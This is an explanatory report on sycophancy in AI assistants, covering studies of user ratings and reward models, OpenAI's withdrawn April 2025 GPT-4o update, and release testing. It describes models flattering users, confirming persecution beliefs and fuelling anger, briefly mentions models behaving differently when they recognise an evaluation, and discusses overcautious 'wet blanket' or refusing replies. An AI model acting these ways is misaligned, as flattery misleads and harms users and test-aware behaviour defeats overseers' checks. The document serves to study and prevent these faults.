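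Even so, the approving version resembled the assistants people were using. GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users about as often as it did. A developer who chose between the two versions on people's ratings alone would have released the one that left people less willing to make amends.

### High ratings for conversations that people may regret

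Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and worked from summaries to protect users' privacy. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about the world, that the user would hand over moral judgements to Claude, and that the user would hand over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

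Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

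These figures describe risk, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted against their values, probably because many of them were voicing regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, seemingly because people can't mark a conversation down for a false belief they still hold.

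The high ratings don't prove that the risky replies caused the approval. People who come for reassurance may rate more generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also caution that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". For example, someone who finds difficult messages exhausting to write may know that Claude's words aren't theirs and still be glad to have them.

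The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour risky replies, as users seemed to. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among the answers. The share of risky choices changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. The reward model was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but optimising for its scores offered no real protection. The AI grader that labelled the replies was inconsistent, and sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

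### Asking later, asking others and following people up

Since regret shows up in ratings, a developer could ask users again after a week. The two ratings can be combined as

$$R = (1-w) \times \text{rating now} + w \times \text{rating later}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the later one. Suppose the user rates the scorching draft 9 out of 10 on the night and 3 a week later, and would have rated the firm draft 7 and then 8. The firm draft gets the higher reward once $w$ is more than about 0.29. Because most users will never answer the second question, the developer would probably have to train a reward model to predict later ratings from the conversations of those who do. These people may not be typical, since someone whose message went badly may be especially keen to answer or may have stopped using the app.

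A later rating also depends on luck, since the sister might forgive a cruel message or take offence at a fair one. Asking later doesn't help with false beliefs that people never come to doubt. In the Claude conversations, most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so they would presumably give the same high rating a week later.

The developer needs an outside judgement for these cases. The Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used provide one for personal disputes, and experts could provide one for medical or legal claims. The test should include equal numbers of disputes in which outsiders thought the user was right and in which they thought the user was wrong. If it included only the second kind, an assistant that always blamed the user would get a perfect score. Reddit readers also have their own biases and hear only one side of the story.

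The developer can also rewrite each dispute from the other person's point of view, keep the facts the same, and ask the assistant about both versions. If the assistant tells each person that the other was wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking. This test doesn't require an outside verdict on who was right.

None of these checks shows how the AI affects people's lives. To find out, the developer can compare randomly assigned groups over several weeks, as Chai Research did, but measure outcomes such as whether people have spoken to the person they quarrelled with, instead of return visits. Such trials have to be large. If 60% of one group and 55% of the other have spoken to that person after a month, the developer needs answers from about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

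Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being. In one, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily took an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Developers therefore shouldn't treat people's willingness to follow advice as proof that it helped them, although a lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm.

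### Reducing sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to value honesty, but the available evidence suggests that this helps only a little. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, a neutral scoring guide led to inappropriate agreement in 37.9% of cases. Guides that favoured the opposite of values such as supportiveness reduced this only to 36.9%. The 2023 study of misconceptions added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the reward model scored. The reward model then chose truthful replies more often, but it remained far worse than a selector that always recognised the truth.

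Changing the training data may work better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the preferred reply agrees with the user, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, then rebalancing the examples. If most users in the data are right, a reward model can score well by favouring agreement. A developer could prevent this by including equal numbers of examples in which the better reply agrees and disagrees with the user. They did not test this recommendation.

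Information about the user can increase inappropriate agreement, which matters because assistants increasingly remember the people they talk to. In one test, 14 models received 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person writing. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

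The profile had less effect when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when the user may need correcting. For the message to the sister, the assistant might use what it knows about the user's preferred length and tone, but ignore a note that the user has always felt badly treated by the family. That note could also be true and relevant, so the assistant could lose useful context by ignoring it.

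The models also gave unwarranted agreement most often to people who seemed least open to disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% for these people and 14.0% for those who seemed most open. A developer who tests only with polite, curious users will therefore underestimate the problem.

Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with some of the Claude models close to zero, so a high rate is evidently avoidable on this kind of test. But the measure doesn't count the opposite mistake, in which the assistant challenges a user who is right, so a model could reach a low rate by arguing with everyone. The developer should report both errors, because an assistant that always sides with the sister fails a user who has a real grievance against her. The messages and profiles were synthetic, so these rates don't predict how often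 real users encounter the problem.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to all of these measures is that they put the developer's judgement above the user's. Sharma and colleagues partly share this worry, arguing that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. An assistant that tells people they behaved unacceptably, as the disapproving version did in the live chat, can overstep as badly as one that flatters them.

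One reply is that users can supply the standard themselves. If most people who sent the angry draft wish a week later that they hadn't, the developer can act on that without a theory of the good life. This argument is strong when the regret is common and lasting, but weaker when people's later judgements also change. Someone who leaves an unhappy relationship may regret it after a week and be grateful after a year, and the developer has to choose which judgement to train on.

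An assistant can also challenge users without taking the decision away from them. In the live chat, the approving model considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. An assistant could mention how the message might look to the sister, then write whichever draft the user wants. This seems only slightly intrusive, and many people hope for it when they ask for advice. The experiments didn't test it separately, so it is unclear how much it would change people's minds.

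An assistant that tries not to influence people can also become paternalistic. When Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model, they treated a direct answer to a moral question as risky. They considered it safer to refuse, ask for consent or turn the question back to the user's own values. By that standard, "Yes, I think you should apologise" is a worse reply than "What matters most to you here?" A user who has thought about a quarrel for days and wants a plain opinion could fairly find the second reply evasive.

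Sharma and colleagues compare deference to a patient's trust in a doctor. They don't regard it as harmful in itself, but say the danger is greater when people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards. This supports letting users choose how much the assistant challenges them, as long as they understand the choice. Letting someone who wants help with a difficult message choose blunt or gentle advice would respect their wishes. But the setting should not let anyone switch off corrections about a heart attack, and the researchers accept that immediate safety comes before autonomy in an acute crisis.

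Defenders of intervention can also point out that developers already influence users. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has chosen to favour what people want in the moment, and its assistant will affect their quarrels either way. Following ratings is therefore not neutral, but that doesn't show that the company's alternative is better.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will reduce sycophancy voluntarily, because it brings users back. They suggest that regulators could require tests for it before release. Someone would still have to decide when an assistant was wrong to agree, and a regulator can't judge a quarrel between sisters any better than a company can. The tests would be easiest to defend where the standard is least controversial, such as when an assistant endorses false medical claims or delusions of persecution, or gives each side of the same dispute the verdict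 it wants.

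## Deciding whether to release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The test scores were good and trial users liked it, but some of the company's testers thought something was wrong. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company then published two accounts of the decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, describes the second as one of the best public summaries of how laboratories make such choices.

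### From candidate to rollback

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and tests the result. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The table shows how OpenAI checked the candidate.

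| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
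| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process either. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

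The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

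About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback also had sycophancy issues.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had changed, which tests it had run and what its testers had said, but it was less sure why the model became sycophantic. In its first account, it attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably made this worse. It also saw memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

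Changes that look harmless separately could plausibly do this together. In the formula for the best possible model, adding to a reply's reward multiplies its odds, so several small additions compound. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a flattering reply 5% of the time, and each of three changes triples the odds. Any one change raises the figure to 14%, but all three raise it to 59%. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change left out, which would have tested this explanation.

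Other people have suggested more specific causes. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert's post also quotes John Schulman, who worked with Gao on over-optimisation and thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a message also judges the reply. Thumbs ratings always come from that person. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which describes the release as premature, quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the trouble came from the instructions rather than the training.

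Sources also disagree about motive. The Decoder reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Lambert calls the release a simple error in training and evaluation, and says that people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories aren't thinking about user retention at all. OpenAI's account doesn't settle this, but its user trial counted usage patterns among the measures of success, so the process could have favoured an engaging model without anyone setting out to build one.

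### Why the checks did not stop the launch

The user trial measured approval, which was part of the problem, because people tend to like advice that takes their side. A bigger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. OpenAI also says it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is hard to see in a short trial.

The safety tests mostly covered users trying to do harm, but sycophancy affects users who mean no harm. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

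Expert testers can catch problems that nobody thought to measure, as long as the problems are common enough. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, testers who check 500 conversations have about a 61% chance of missing it ($0.999^{500}$). That rises to 78% if they recognise the fault only half the time. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 3,000 checks, even if testers recognise the fault every time. Yet if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a fault this rare affects 500,000 conversations a week.

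Developers are much more likely to find the fault if they test conversations likely to trigger it, but they can choose those conversations only if they already suspect the fault. If it appears in one in 20 replies to users who are wrong and want support, a test of 60 such replies has about a 95% chance of finding it.

In April 2025 the spot checks worked at least in part, because the fault was evidently common enough for some testers to notice. But they couldn't say exactly what it was, and the company had numbers that favored release. Lambert estimates that hundreds of measurements would have fed into the decision, and says researchers naturally trust these over a gut feeling. Slightly odd models are also common. Outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt might release very little.

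OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed. Suppose it had sent both versions 500 messages from users who were wrong, and the old version had agreed with 10% of them and the new one with 20%. The 10-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 4 points, which would have been clear evidence for the testers' impression.

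### Which promises OpenAI kept

Across its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.
- Give expert testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- Improve the offline tests and user trials.
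- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, and let users choose between several default personalities.

OpenAI had a sycophancy test in place for its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a sycophantic reply, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040.

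A model trained against a sycophancy score may partly learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so results from real traffic are a useful check. In early user trials, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

OpenAI also introduced new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with an update described in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The addendum reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%.

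A developer also needs to decide what score is good enough, because a test can't block a launch without a pass mark. In OpenAI's figures for the next models, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.785 on the reliance test, where 1 would mean no reply broke the company's policies, and its successor in GPT-5.2 scored 0.955. The faster version slipped slightly, from 0.945 to 0.938. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so a score of 0.785 doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary replies were bad, but OpenAI still released GPT-5.1 with that score.

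OpenAI has also widened its checks beyond its testers' own conversations. For GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample resembling real traffic. The Decoder reports that customisable personalities returned in October 2025, as OpenAI had promised. Outsiders can't easily check whether testers' doubts now carry more weight, because a table of scores doesn't record who objected to a launch or what happened next.

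### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protesters missed the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update, which had been gone for months. They especially missed its friendliness, which users also raised in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to The Decoder, this is why OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in October.

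The protests could show that users had good reasons to want GPT-4o, which OpenAI had taken away. Many had talked to it for months, so their opinion was better informed than a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy, so someone who missed a familiar tone or a good partner for creative writing wasn't necessarily asking for flattery.

The protests could also be a sign of dependence, since the people who relied on GPT-4o most would have had the strongest reason to complain. The Decoder warns that an empathetic chatbot is risky for unstable people who see it as a real friend, and says OpenAI's own data suggest this affects about three million people a week.

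Each reading is probably true of some users, but the protests alone can't show how many. People who complain aren't a random sample, and distress at losing something fits either reading. OpenAI could have learned more by asking a random sample of GPT-4o's regular users how they were doing before the change and again some weeks later. If most had soon found other company or were just as happy with GPT-5, dependence would be less of a worry. Lasting distress would be harder to interpret, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

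Even if the attachment was unhealthy, removing the model suddenly could hurt the people who relied on it most. That is a reason to give notice and make the change gradually, but a weaker reason to keep the model indefinitely. A warmer tone was a reasonable compromise, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tone didn't change how much the AI's verdict swayed people. But given the Oxford results on warmth and errors, OpenAI also needed to test the warmer version for accuracy.

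### How developers test their models in late 2026

Developers now rely heavily on simulated conversations, which can reveal problems that build up over many turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a bad message earlier in a conversation lowers the score even if the last one is fine. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

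Anthropic runs a broader automated audit. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, some of them routine conversations with simulated users. A separate judge model scored each session on several dozen qualities. The scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Later that month, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit results of any model so far.

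Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction.

Rare faults may not appear even in 4,100 sessions. If the sessions were random conversations, there would be a 66% chance that none of them showed a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of sessions.

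Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness seemed to affect Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. A model that corrects a simulated user because it suspects a test might still agree with a real user, so developers also need to check samples of real conversations after launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

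### A release checklist

Some of these steps are among OpenAI's promises, and the others follow from what went wrong.

1. Before testing, write down which faults will block the launch and how common each may be.
2. Test the combined model for every fault, even if each change passed separately.
3. Include messages from users who are wrong and want agreement, and an equal number from users who are right.
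4. In user trials, have people other than the user judge a sample of the replies.
5. Ask expert testers for a verdict before they see the scores. If they have doubts, delay the launch until a targeted test has looked for the cause.
6. Release to a small share of users first. One per cent of 500 million is still 5 million people, enough to reveal many rare faults.
7. Keep the old version ready, and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback.
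8. Tell users what has changed, and give them notice before withdrawing a model they may rely on.
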